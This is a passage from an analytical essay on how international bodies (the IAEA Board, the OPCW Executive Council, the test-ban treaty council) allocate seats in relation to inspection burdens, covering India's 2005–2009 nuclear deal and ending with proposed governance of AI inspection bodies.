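The designated members would have lost the power to block such decisions by themselves under the proposals of 1977 and 1978, but kept it under every later plan in the table. The loss of this power was probably not the whole reason for the resistance, because the designated members included India and Brazil, which supported the 1977 proposal. Still, the pattern suggests that industrial states could tolerate a much larger Board as long as designated seats grew too.

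The amendment is still not in force. Sixty states had accepted it by 2017 and 68 by 2025, about one a year. The IAEA has also gained members, which raised the number of acceptances required from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. At the recent pace, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about half a century, even if no more states joined the IAEA.

Agreeing on the list may be even harder. In 1998, Arab members told the Board that they could accept any solution that did not put Israel in their area before a comprehensive peace in the Middle East. Slovenia then proposed raising the majority for confirming the list from two-thirds to 90%, and requiring consensus within an area for any change to that area's part of the list. This helped the amendment pass in 1999, but it also lets four of the Board's 35 members block the list. No list has been adopted. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft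 existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

### States that cannot stand

A state that belongs to no area group cannot be elected to the Board. The groups decide whom to admit, IAEA staff cannot assign a state to one, and a state's location does not by itself determine its membership. In 2023 Kazakhstan circulated a list of 17 states without a group. Israel is the best known, but most of the others, including Nepal, Cambodia, Fiji and several other Pacific island states, are not parties to any comparable dispute.

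Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, which would have given it a strong claim to a reserved seat under the rules of 1956. In 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years, although it had fully complied with its obligations as a member. In 2023 the conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. In 2024 Argentina, chairing a group of sympathetic states, suggested that any group that did not answer an application should give up one elected seat, one time only, to a state without a group, but the idea was not adopted.

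Just before the 2025 General Conference, Kazakhstan announced that it would stand for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it apparently was. After intensive talks, partly on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected before the Board's November meeting. Kazakhstan was admitted. It had complied for decades without gaining entry, and got in by threatening to disrupt an election. In September 2026, twelve states still had no group, and most of them had not accepted the amendment that would require them to be given one.

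### A self-perpetuating Board?

At the 2015 General Conference, Iran began criticising the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership of certain States with advanced levels of nuclear ...". It argued that this left the conference subordinate to a body on which most member states could never sit. States that belonged to a group could in fact sit on the Board, but "self-perpetuating" is fair, since the designated members have a say in their own redesignation.

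The share of IAEA members with a seat has also fallen. The figures up to 1973 are Egypt's, from a Board debate of 1983.

| Year | IAEA members | Board seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% |
| 2025 | about 180 | 35 | 19% |

In 1995 the African states asked for a Board at least a third the size of the membership, which would now mean at least 60 seats. The 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board to only 24% of the membership.

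Britain replied to Iran that the Board was the IAEA's highest policy-making body, and the United States replied that the 1999 amendment was the proper way to change it. Neither reply explains why the same states should keep their seats. The European Union had made a better case in 1997, arguing that states with large nuclear industries had a legitimate interest in helping to make decisions that directly affected them. A board that judges technical evidence also needs members who understand it, and long service helps them do so.

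Expertise is a good reason to have advanced states on the Board, but not to let them choose themselves. The argument from continuity is weaker. Elected members lack continuity partly because the Statute bars them from serving consecutive terms, a restriction that the United States and the Soviet Union both defended in 1977, arguing that it spread participation more widely. If long service is valuable, elected members should be allowed it too. Buchanan and Keohane ask that an institution's terms stay open to revision, and the Board falls short because reform now depends on a list that nobody dares to publish.

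### Has resentment weakened inspection?

In 1977, governments seeking changes to the Board wrote that fairer representation would strengthen members' commitment to their obligations. The Philippines argued that safeguards depended on a climate of confidence. In 1986, Italy warned of "serious discontent" among states whose cooperation the IAEA needed. All of these governments wanted changes to the Board, so their warnings were also bargaining arguments.

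There is little sign that the predictions came true. In Mayhew's account of the years since 1977, no state turns inspectors away because of the Board's composition. South Africa's delegate complained in 1997 that the existing balance "imposed more and more obligations on developing countries", but he insisted that his country's commitment to the NPT was beyond doubt. Kazakhstan kept to its obligations throughout its exclusion. Iran has criticised the Board and clashed with inspectors, but its wish to enrich uranium and its conflicts with the United States and Israel explain those clashes more simply than a grievance about seats does.

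Industrial states resisted a larger Board for two decades, the dispute over Israel then delayed the list, and many governments have never got round to accepting the amendment. Together, these obstacles held back reform more than resentment did.

The evidence on compliance is weak, however. A history of negotiations over seats might not mention a government that answered inspectors' questions slowly or withheld voluntary cooperation. Safeguards agreements are also binding, so a resentful state would risk a lot by breaking one. Resentment is more likely to affect inspections that states are free to refuse, such as those under the Additional Protocol, a set of wider inspection rights that the Board approved in 1997. A fair test would compare how soon states with and without regular seats accepted the Protocol, allowing for the size of their nuclear programmes and their alliances.

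## 1989 to 2026: seats for states with large chemical industries or monitoring stations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, matches seats with inspection more closely than the nuclear or Antarctic treaties do. Because many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons, inspectors visit civilian plants as well as military sites, and states with more of the relevant plants can expect more visits. The Convention also reserves some seats on its governing Executive Council for the states with the largest chemical industries, so the same states tend to receive inspectors and hold seats. At the IAEA, by contrast, the five leading states could hold seats without admitting an inspector.

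Every member also gives up chemical weapons. Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, contrast this with the NPT's two classes of state, and argue that equal obligations encouraged more governments to join. By September 2025 only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

### Which plants receive inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. The Convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and other toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals are common industrial products.

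Negotiators argued for years about how far to go beyond these lists. The chairman of the negotiating committee described the compromise in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). A state would have to declare any site that made more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold was 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. This rule is based on activity, like a compute threshold for AI.

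The chairman also tried to limit the burden on industry. States would declare whole sites, but inspectors would concentrate on the relevant plants within them. Inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals would start only in the fourth year. Members would share the cost of industry inspections according to the United Nations budget scale, so a state with many chemical plants would not pay more for being inspected more often.

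The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states by the end of August 2025, an average of about 60 per state. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reported 393 inspections in India by November 2024, about 8% of the total and more than six times the average. China's Foreign Ministry counted 710 up to March 2025, but that figure is not directly comparable because it includes visits to chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War.

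### The talks over the Council, 1989 to 1992

Governments consulted on the Council's membership every year from 1989 to 1992. De Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, reported that proposals ranged from 15 to 35 members and that about 25 looked likely at the end of 1991. Most plans combined the UN's five regional groups with some weight for the size of a country's chemical industry and political considerations.

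One plan would have given seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and divided the rest equally among the regions. The Soviet Union had asked for the same arrangement at the nuclear agency in 1955. De Guttry thought the plan had no real chance, partly because states had long criticised the Security Council's own membership. The plan would also have privileged five states for their status, when the Convention's main attraction was that it treated states alike. Germany and Japan would have had no guaranteed seats, although both had larger chemical industries than some of the five.

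When the 1992 session opened, most delegations still wanted a Council of about 30. By June the draft had 40 seats. The chairman wrote that only a larger Council could satisfy both the states with large industries and those that wanted a fair chance to serve. The final text has 41 seats. Governments had enlarged the IAEA's Board in 1970 for much the same reason.

Regional groups also disagreed about how firmly to reserve the industry seats. Some were ready to give their largest chemical producers permanent seats, while others refused and wanted room to consider security or the claims of smaller subregions. Because the wording had to be the same for all regions, the drafters wrote that certain seats would go "as a rule" to the states with the most significant industries.

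### Sixteen seats out of forty-one

Paragraph 23 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization* divides the Council as follows:

| Region | Seats | Tied to chemical industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Asia | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Western Europe and other states | 10 | 5 | 50% |
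| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 41 | 16 | 39% |

Each region proposes its own members, and the conference of all member states elects them for two years. Regions are supposed to identify the largest industries using "internationally reported and published data". This is more guidance than the IAEA's Statute gives for "most advanced", but it doesn't specify whether to count sales, tonnage or something else. Regions must also consider "other regional factors", which the text does not define.

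The OPCW does not label the industry seats in its list of Council members for May 2024 to May 2025, but China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Britain probably held most of them. These nine have sat on the Council more or less continuously since 1997. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and South Africa were also members that year. The largest producers, then, are inspected often and regularly hold seats.

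The match is looser among smaller producers. The Netherlands, Switzerland and Canada have substantial chemical industries but had no seat in 2024–25, while Rwanda and El Salvador had seats. One reason is that every member has a right to serve in rotation. Another is that the rule ranks states only within their region, so the third-largest producer in Africa has a claim to an industry seat but the second-largest in Eastern Europe does not, even if it has many more plants and receives many more inspectors.

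### Did the negotiators link the seats to inspection?

In the 1992 note, the chairman wrote that, apart from states with weapons to destroy, the Convention would put "the largest burden" on countries with a particularly significant chemical industry. The chairman added that their presence and contributions would be essential for the Council to work well. Nothing in the IAEA's early negotiations comes as close to saying that states should have seats because they will be inspected.

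Still, the note gives no example of a government that made a seat a condition of accepting inspection. The argument for the seats is that those most affected by an organisation's decisions should help to make them, as the European Union also said about the IAEA's Board in 1997. The seats were given in recognition of the burden of inspection, and the states concerned might well have accepted that burden without them.

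The treatment of states with chemical weapons also suggests that inspection alone did not earn a seat. If it had, these states would have had the strongest claim. By August 2025, inspectors had made 3,518 visits to weapons sites, in far fewer states than the industry visits. Under the draft, these states also had to pay for checks on the destruction of their weapons, as developing countries had insisted, though a bilateral inspection agreement could reduce the bill. Yet no seat is tied to having a stockpile. The drafters may have seen no need for a separate rule, since the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, could expect seats anyway because of their industries.

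Industrial states had other reasons to join. The final Convention forbids members to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, so a producer whose government stayed out risked losing customers. The chairman had left specific rules on such trade out of the June draft, so they cannot explain the compromise he described, but they were in the text that governments signed in 1993. Access to markets directly benefits the companies that have to admit inspectors, while a Council seat goes to their government and helps them only indirectly.

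Members can also suspend a state's privileges under the Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and its forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and to hold office, the first time they had done this to any member, according to FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024). If a state turned inspectors away, the other members could decide to impose the same penalty. The state would still have to admit inspectors, because under Article VIII no member can lose its membership.

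### Stopping a challenge inspection

Any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in the suspect's territory. This was among the hardest parts of the Convention to negotiate, because a team might inspect a military base that had nothing to do with chemicals. Some delegations wanted to give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others up to 144 hours, and one proposal was for six months. The compromise lets the state cover or remove sensitive items while it tries to show in other ways that it is complying.

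Delegations were just as divided over the Council's role. Some wanted the inspection to go ahead without any vote. One group wanted two-thirds of the Council to approve it first. Others would have let the Council stop an inspection only by consensus. Under the rule they adopted, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. With 41 members,

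votes needed to stop an inspection = ¾ × 41 = 30.75, rounded up to 31.

The 16 industry-linked members could not stop an inspection alone. They would need 15 others to join them, and any 11 members can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by declining to vote against it. Article IX also bars the accuser and the accused from voting, which makes an inspection harder to stop because the threshold is still three-quarters of the whole Council. If both had seats, opponents would need 31 of the remaining 39 votes.

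The choice of rule mattered more than the number of reserved seats:

| Rule | Members needed to prevent the inspection | Could the 16 do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds must approve (proposed) | 14 | Yes |
| Three-quarters must object (adopted) | 31 | No |
| Everyone must object (proposed) | 41 | No |

Most other matters of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28, so 14 members can block them. The 16 could therefore block the draft budget or a finding that a state had broken the Convention, even if two of them voted in favour. The other 25 members could also block these matters, so neither group can pass them without some support from the other. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the two-thirds is a share of all members, not just those who vote.

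The drafters thus gave industrial states influence over the organisation's ordinary business but almost none over whether another member that suspected them could have inspectors sent. This division is sensible, but the limit on their influence over inspections remained untested as of October 2025 because no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW holds exercises to prepare for one.

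### Russia loses its seat

Eastern Europe has one industry-linked seat, and Russia held a seat on the Council continuously from 1997. In March 2023, Romania was standing unopposed to chair the Council. An official close to the OPCW told FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tougher action against Moscow, that Russia had asked for a guarantee of its own seat in return for its vote. The other members refused.

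Regional groups normally agree on a list of candidates, and the conference approves it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Eastern European states could no longer agree, so all the OPCW's members chose among the candidates by secret ballot. In November 2023 Russia won 65 votes, one fewer than it needed, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. Its support has fallen at every election since.

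| Election | Winners in Eastern Europe | Russia's votes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

Ukraine's total for 2025 comes from *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025). The figures for 2026 come from Ukraine's foreign minister, quoted in *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (Ukrinform, 2026).

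Before the 2024 vote, Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, defended its claim to a seat much as the chairman had defended industry seats in 1992. He said Russia had "almost 37% of all declared objects in Eastern Europe" open to OPCW inspection and had destroyed the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons. TASS's *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council* reports the speech and mentions no threat to close the plants. Russia's failed bid is the clearest example of a government demanding a seat because of the inspections it receives.

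Russia has a reasonable case under Article VIII. Its chemical industry is probably the most significant in the region, although the number of declared sites is not the same as the size of an industry, and under the text such a state should have a seat "as a rule". Four defeats in a row seem inconsistent with that wording, but it does allow exceptions, and the voters had serious grounds for one. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, from Lithuania's Foreign Ministry, attributes the 2023 result to the war and to Russian violations of the Convention. FDD lists the use of the nerve agent Novichok against critics of the Kremlin and the reported use of riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies violating the Convention. If the charges are true, they are a better reason to refuse a seat than the one many Antarctic members gave for refusing Belarus.

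After the 2026 vote, Tarabrin complained that countries with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). That would be at least 14 of the 41 seats, and 14 is the minimum needed to block a decision. His count is plausible, since 13 members of the 2024–25 Council belonged to NATO. But Russia's return would take only one seat from that group, and states outside it would still have more than enough votes to block decisions they disliked.

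Russia lost its seat but kept all its duties under the Convention, which is a warning to any government weighing whether to admit inspectors. When a privilege depends on election, the other members can respond to bad conduct without changing the treaty, so the privilege is easier to justify to them. It is also a weaker inducement, because a state that opens its plants cannot be sure of keeping the seat. The IAEA's designated seats are much more secure.

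### The test-ban treaty's council

A second treaty with a similar council, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996. It forbids all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of stations monitors for them using seismic, underwater-sound and low-frequency sound sensors, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. Under the treaty, a member can request an on-site inspection if the data look suspicious. The treaty is not in force because 44 listed states with nuclear reactors or research must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, India has not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

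Article II provides for an Executive Council of 51 members. At least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen for their nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty and for any or all of three other criteria, which each region ranks for itself: the number of monitoring stations they host, their expertise in monitoring, and their contribution to the budget. A region with ten seats must therefore reserve at least four for these states. One further seat per region goes to the state that has gone longest without one, with ties settled by alphabetical order. The region fills the rest by rotation or election.

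| Region | Seats | Minimum chosen by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 51 | 20 |

An on-site inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so the number of members that can prevent one is

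blocking votes = 51 − 30 + 1 = 22.

Twenty capability-based members could not block an inspection on their own, because the other 31 could still supply the 30 votes needed to approve it. But 20 is the minimum. If two regions each chose one more member on these grounds, the group would reach 22 and could block any inspection. During the talks, China had favoured a two-thirds majority, which would have required 34 votes. Any 18 members could then have blocked an inspection, so the minimum of 20 would have been enough.

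The test-ban rule protects a suspected state much better than the chemical weapons rule does. An inspection under the test-ban treaty is blocked if 22 of 51 members withhold their support, whereas blocking a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 31 of 41 members to vote against it. The members seated for their capabilities would include rivals and so be unlikely to vote together, but a nuclear-armed state with many allies could hope to find 22.

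The test-ban seats are also harder to read as compensation for inspection. The treaty provides for no routine visits, and on-site inspections would be rare. Monitoring stations mostly observe events elsewhere, and geography largely determines where they have to be. Hosting one is closer to supplying uranium to the early IAEA than to opening a factory to outsiders. The criterion of nuclear capability favours states that other members might want to inspect, but being open does not help a state meet it.

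States have hosted monitoring facilities without receiving Council seats in return. More than 300 of the network's 337 planned stations and laboratories are working, but the Council, whose seats were meant to reward their hosts, has never met. Hosts do have some say, because every signatory, whether or not it hosts a facility, can take part in the commission that runs the network until the treaty takes effect.

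## 2005 to 2026: India accepts inspection for nuclear trade

India developed nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) while holding a designated seat on the IAEA's Board. It did not need to accept inspectors to gain a place in the agency, but it did need uranium. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 those rules barred most sales to India because it would not let inspectors check all its nuclear material. Between 2005 and 2009 India won an exception by opening some of its reactors to the IAEA, and it was unusually frank about what it expected in return.

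### The bargain of July 2005

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the terms in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush described India as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should acquire "the same benefits and advantages as other such states". He promised to ask Congress to change American law and to press other suppliers to change their rules. Singh agreed to take on "the same responsibilities and practices" as leading nuclear countries such as the United States. India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and open the civil ones to IAEA inspection. It would also continue its pause in nuclear testing and not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

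The description of India as a "responsible state" was new. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and India is not one of them. *The Indo-US nuclear deal has generated a lot of heat*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, presents the term as a category that the two governments coined together. In *Joining the Club*, an article for a Pakistani magazine, Farooq wrote that it amounted to "virtual nuclear weapons status".

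Naming the United States as the model also limited the inspections India had to accept, because the United States admits inspectors only to civil sites that it chooses to list.

### Eight reactors opened, eight kept back

In March 2006, India's Ministry of External Affairs published the country's separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). The plan offered for inspection 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction, not counting India's experimental breeders. The government alone would decide which plants were civil. It would exclude from inspection any plant whose inspection might harm national security, and any plant on a larger military site, even if that plant did no military work.

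The total of 14 overstates what was new. Inspectors already visited four of these reactors, and two more were Russian-built units at Kudankulam that would have come under inspection anyway as a condition of the sale. Varadarajan (2006), in *Nuclear separation plan*, named the reactors on each side of the line:

| Reactors | Number | Capacity (megawatts) | Open to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2 | 4 | 620 | Already |
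| Kudankulam 1–2 | 2 | 2,000 | Required by the Russian sale |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | 1,760 | Because of the deal |
| Madras 1–2, Tarapur 3–4, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 | 2,400 | No |

India preferred to measure its offer by capacity, arguing that its own reactors were small. On that measure,

inspected share = (620 + 2,000 + 1,760) ÷ 6,780 = 65%.

The ministry compared this share with 19% at the time. But the share would have reached 39% once Kudankulam was finished even without the eight additional reactors, so the deal added about 26 percentage points. Capacity is also a poor guide to military value, because India's small heavy-water reactors can change fuel while running, which makes them better suited to producing plutonium for weapons than the large Russian ones.

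India refused to open its fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, to inspection, saying the technology was still experimental. It also promised to shut an old research reactor, CIRUS, in 2010. The ministry wrote that the two governments had agreed not to constrain the weapons programme.

### Fuel before inspectors

In July 2008 the communist parties withdrew their support for Singh's government over the deal, and the government had to survive a confidence vote. Part of its answer to critics was that India could be sure of fuel before it opened any more facilities to inspection. The IAEA's Board, which included India, approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted its restrictions on 6 September, and the US Congress approved the American trade agreement soon afterwards. India did not put its first 14 facilities, eight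 of them reactors, on the list for inspection until October 2009.

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) is unusually explicit about the exchange. Its preamble calls access to the international fuel market "an essential basis of India's concurrence" to inspection. India adds facilities to the inspection list "on the basis of its sole determination", as the nuclear-weapon states do under their voluntary offers. But India cannot simply remove a plant once it is listed, and in its separation plan it promised inspection "in perpetuity". In that respect India accepted stricter terms than the United States had. The preamble also allows India to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stops arriving. A future government might read that phrase as permission to end inspection, although nothing in the operative articles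 grants it.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, the decision usually known as the waiver, sets out the suppliers' side of the exchange. Governments may sell nuclear goods to India for use in facilities that the IAEA inspects. They must still apply their stricter rules to sensitive technology, such as enrichment, and tell one another which sales they have approved. The decision is based on India's promises, including the pause in nuclear testing, but a test would not automatically end trade. Any member that thinks circumstances have changed can call for consultations.

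This comes closer to an exchange than any of the reserved seats at the IAEA, because an Indian reactor closed to inspectors cannot lawfully receive fuel from the group's members. The US Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to check the latest IAEA list of inspected facilities before they sell, to see where they may send their goods.

### What the trade brought

India imported about 18,843 tonnes of uranium for inspected reactors between 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to the Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Reactors running on imported fuel generated 3.7 billion kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 and 39.2 billion in 2024–25. India's Department of Atomic Energy told the upper house of parliament in April 2026 that total nuclear generation rose from 17.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007–08 to 56.7 billion in 2024–25. Nearly all the growth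 therefore came from imported fuel.

Foreign reactors have been slower to arrive. Russia is helping build four more at Kudankulam, but the French project at Jaitapur and the American one at Kovvada stalled. The department blames a 2010 law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Parliament replaced the law in December 2025, yet in March 2026 the department told the lower house that talks with American companies about Kovvada were continuing. The United States had done most of the diplomatic work for the waiver, while the uranium came from Canada, France, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022).

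The market was still opening in 2026. In July, Australia agreed to sell uranium to India after 12 years of delay (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). In August, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (The Express Tribune, 2026) described plans to let private and foreign investors into the industry. The waiver allowed suppliers to trade with India but could not oblige them to, so a state that opens its plants to inspection in return for such a promise may wait a long time for some of the benefits.

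### No vote on the suppliers' rules

India agreed in 2008 to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines without belonging to the group. Under the waiver, the chair consults India about changes to the rules, but India has no part in the decision. Members decide by consensus, so each can block a change.

India has sought membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, lists legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's aims. India can already buy fuel and reactors, so its main gain from membership would probably be influence over future rules, including rules aimed at India.

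The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Seoul in June 2016 and reached no decision on India's membership, agreeing only to keep discussing states outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). All the group's members belong to the NPT. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* names China, Switzerland and Austria among those unwilling to relax the principle that members should belong to the treaty. American officials have blamed China alone. In June 2026 India was still collecting promises of support, most recently from Slovakia, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

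The same consensus rule applied in 2008 and 2016, but the outcomes differed. In 2008 six governments openly opposed the waiver, and any one of them could have stopped it. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom attributes their retreat to "strong-arm pressure" from Washington. That pressure did not work on China in 2016. Members may also have found trade easier to concede than membership, since they can suspend sales if India misbehaves, whereas India as a member could veto any attempt to restrain it.

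### Did India gain by staying outside the NPT?

Critics thought the bargain was unfair to states that had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection under the NPT. India kept its weapons, chose which plants to open to inspection, and still got access to fuel and reactors. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" in its *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008). The association also rejected the Bush administration's claim that the deal would bring India into the nonproliferation mainstream.

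The complaint about fairness is hard to answer. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspection in the 1990s, yet India obtained much of the same trade on easier terms. Argentina and Brazil nevertheless appear among the governments that adopted the waiver by consensus in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), so they at least found the unfairness tolerable. No government appears to have left the NPT since then to seek terms like India's, although some may have become less willing to accept new obligations, which would be harder to detect.

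Supporters argued that India was not going to give up its weapons, so the realistic alternative to partial inspection was less inspection. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), Singh presented the waiver as recognition of India's good record and the end of its isolation.

The facility counts mostly back the supporters' case. India opened the last of the 14 promised reactors to inspectors in December 2014, the final year of its timetable. By August 2020 inspectors had access to 29 facilities, 20 of them reactors, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). Four of the six additional reactors were of Indian design and built without a foreign supplier. India could have classed these four as military and run them on its own uranium, but it opened them to inspection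 so that it could import fuel for them. Its record on smaller sites is more mixed. India had promised to open stores for used fuel at Tarapur and Rajasthan by 2009, but the Tarapur store was not listed for inspection until 2012, and the Rajasthan store was not listed separately in 2020.

The deal has not changed the division India made in 2006 between the facilities it opens to inspection and those it does not. In April 2026, inspected reactors running on imported fuel made up 6,380 of India's 8,780 megawatts of nuclear capacity, or 73%. The remaining 2,400 megawatts matches the capacity of the eight reactors that India withheld from inspection. By October 2026, the larger breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which India had also refused to open, had achieved a sustained chain reaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa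 Bandhu'* (2026). Inspectors can therefore help to keep foreign uranium out of Indian bombs, but they cannot limit how many bombs India makes from its own uranium.

Critics also feared that imports would free Indian uranium for weapons. In 2024–25, India generated 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear power without imported fuel, slightly more than its whole nuclear industry generated in 2007–08, so it does not seem to have taken much of its own uranium out of power stations. But without imports, India would have had to either leave reactors idle or fuel them with uranium that the military might want. The critics' worry was therefore reasonable, even if no extra bomb can be traced to the waiver.

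### Pakistan asks for the same

Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, asked Washington for a similar agreement. Bush refused during a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, saying that India and Pakistan had different needs and histories. He was almost certainly referring in part to A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme, who had supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India had promised in 2005 not to spread such technology, so Pakistan's record was a fair reason for treating it differently.

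The waiver applied to India by name. The United States and the other suppliers never turned India's commitments into conditions that any state could meet, so Pakistan could not earn the same status by changing its conduct. Pakistan would have had a good case if openness had been the test, because the IAEA inspects all of its power reactors, while India keeps eight of its own closed to inspectors. Both countries also keep inspectors out of the plants that serve their weapons.

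Pakistan found another supplier in China, which kept building reactors there after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, arguing that an earlier agreement covered the sales. Other members doubted this, but the exception they had just made for India made it harder for them to insist on the rule. Inspectors have access to these reactors too, so Pakistan also received nuclear trade in return for inspection, but without the recognition that India received.

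In May 2016, Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group a week after India did. China wanted one set of criteria for all applicants outside the NPT. This would be fairer than another exception for India, but it also suited Pakistan, China's ally. The group decides by consensus, so if India entered first, it could keep Pakistan out indefinitely.

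## 2023 to 2026: proposed AI inspection bodies and a seat rule based on compute

India opened reactors to inspectors in return for nuclear fuel, but got no vote on the suppliers' rules. One of the most detailed plans for an AI inspection body offers states much the same exchange, with advanced chips instead of fuel. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" multiplied in 2023, when António Guterres supported the idea. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) found few attempts to turn such calls into concrete proposals, and offered a draft treaty that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers have since worked out compute thresholds, chip registers and monitoring devices in some detail, but have paid much less attention to who would govern the inspectors.

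### Who would sit and vote

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements, including the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes four linked institutions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence.

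| Proposal | Seats and votes | Inspection | Inducement | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Permanent seats or extra power for leading AI states | On-site and short-notice visits among the options | Shared AI applications | Number of seats, measure of leadership, voting rule |
| Belfield | None specified for the agency | Remote monitoring first, data centre visits last | Access to advanced chips | Who would govern the agency |
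| Draft treaty | Council of the United States and China, acting by consensus | Continuous checks at all but small clusters of chips | Security, AI infrastructure, sanctions on outsiders | Which other states would join the council |

Wasil and colleagues noted that the IAEA and the OPCW both favour technically advanced states for some seats and divide the others among regions. They thought a broad AI agreement could also favour states that lead in "AI expertise", but they did not describe the extra power as being given in return for inspection. One of their cases also shows a risk of deciding by consensus. Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, and the other members cannot expel it because the arrangement has no procedure for doing so.

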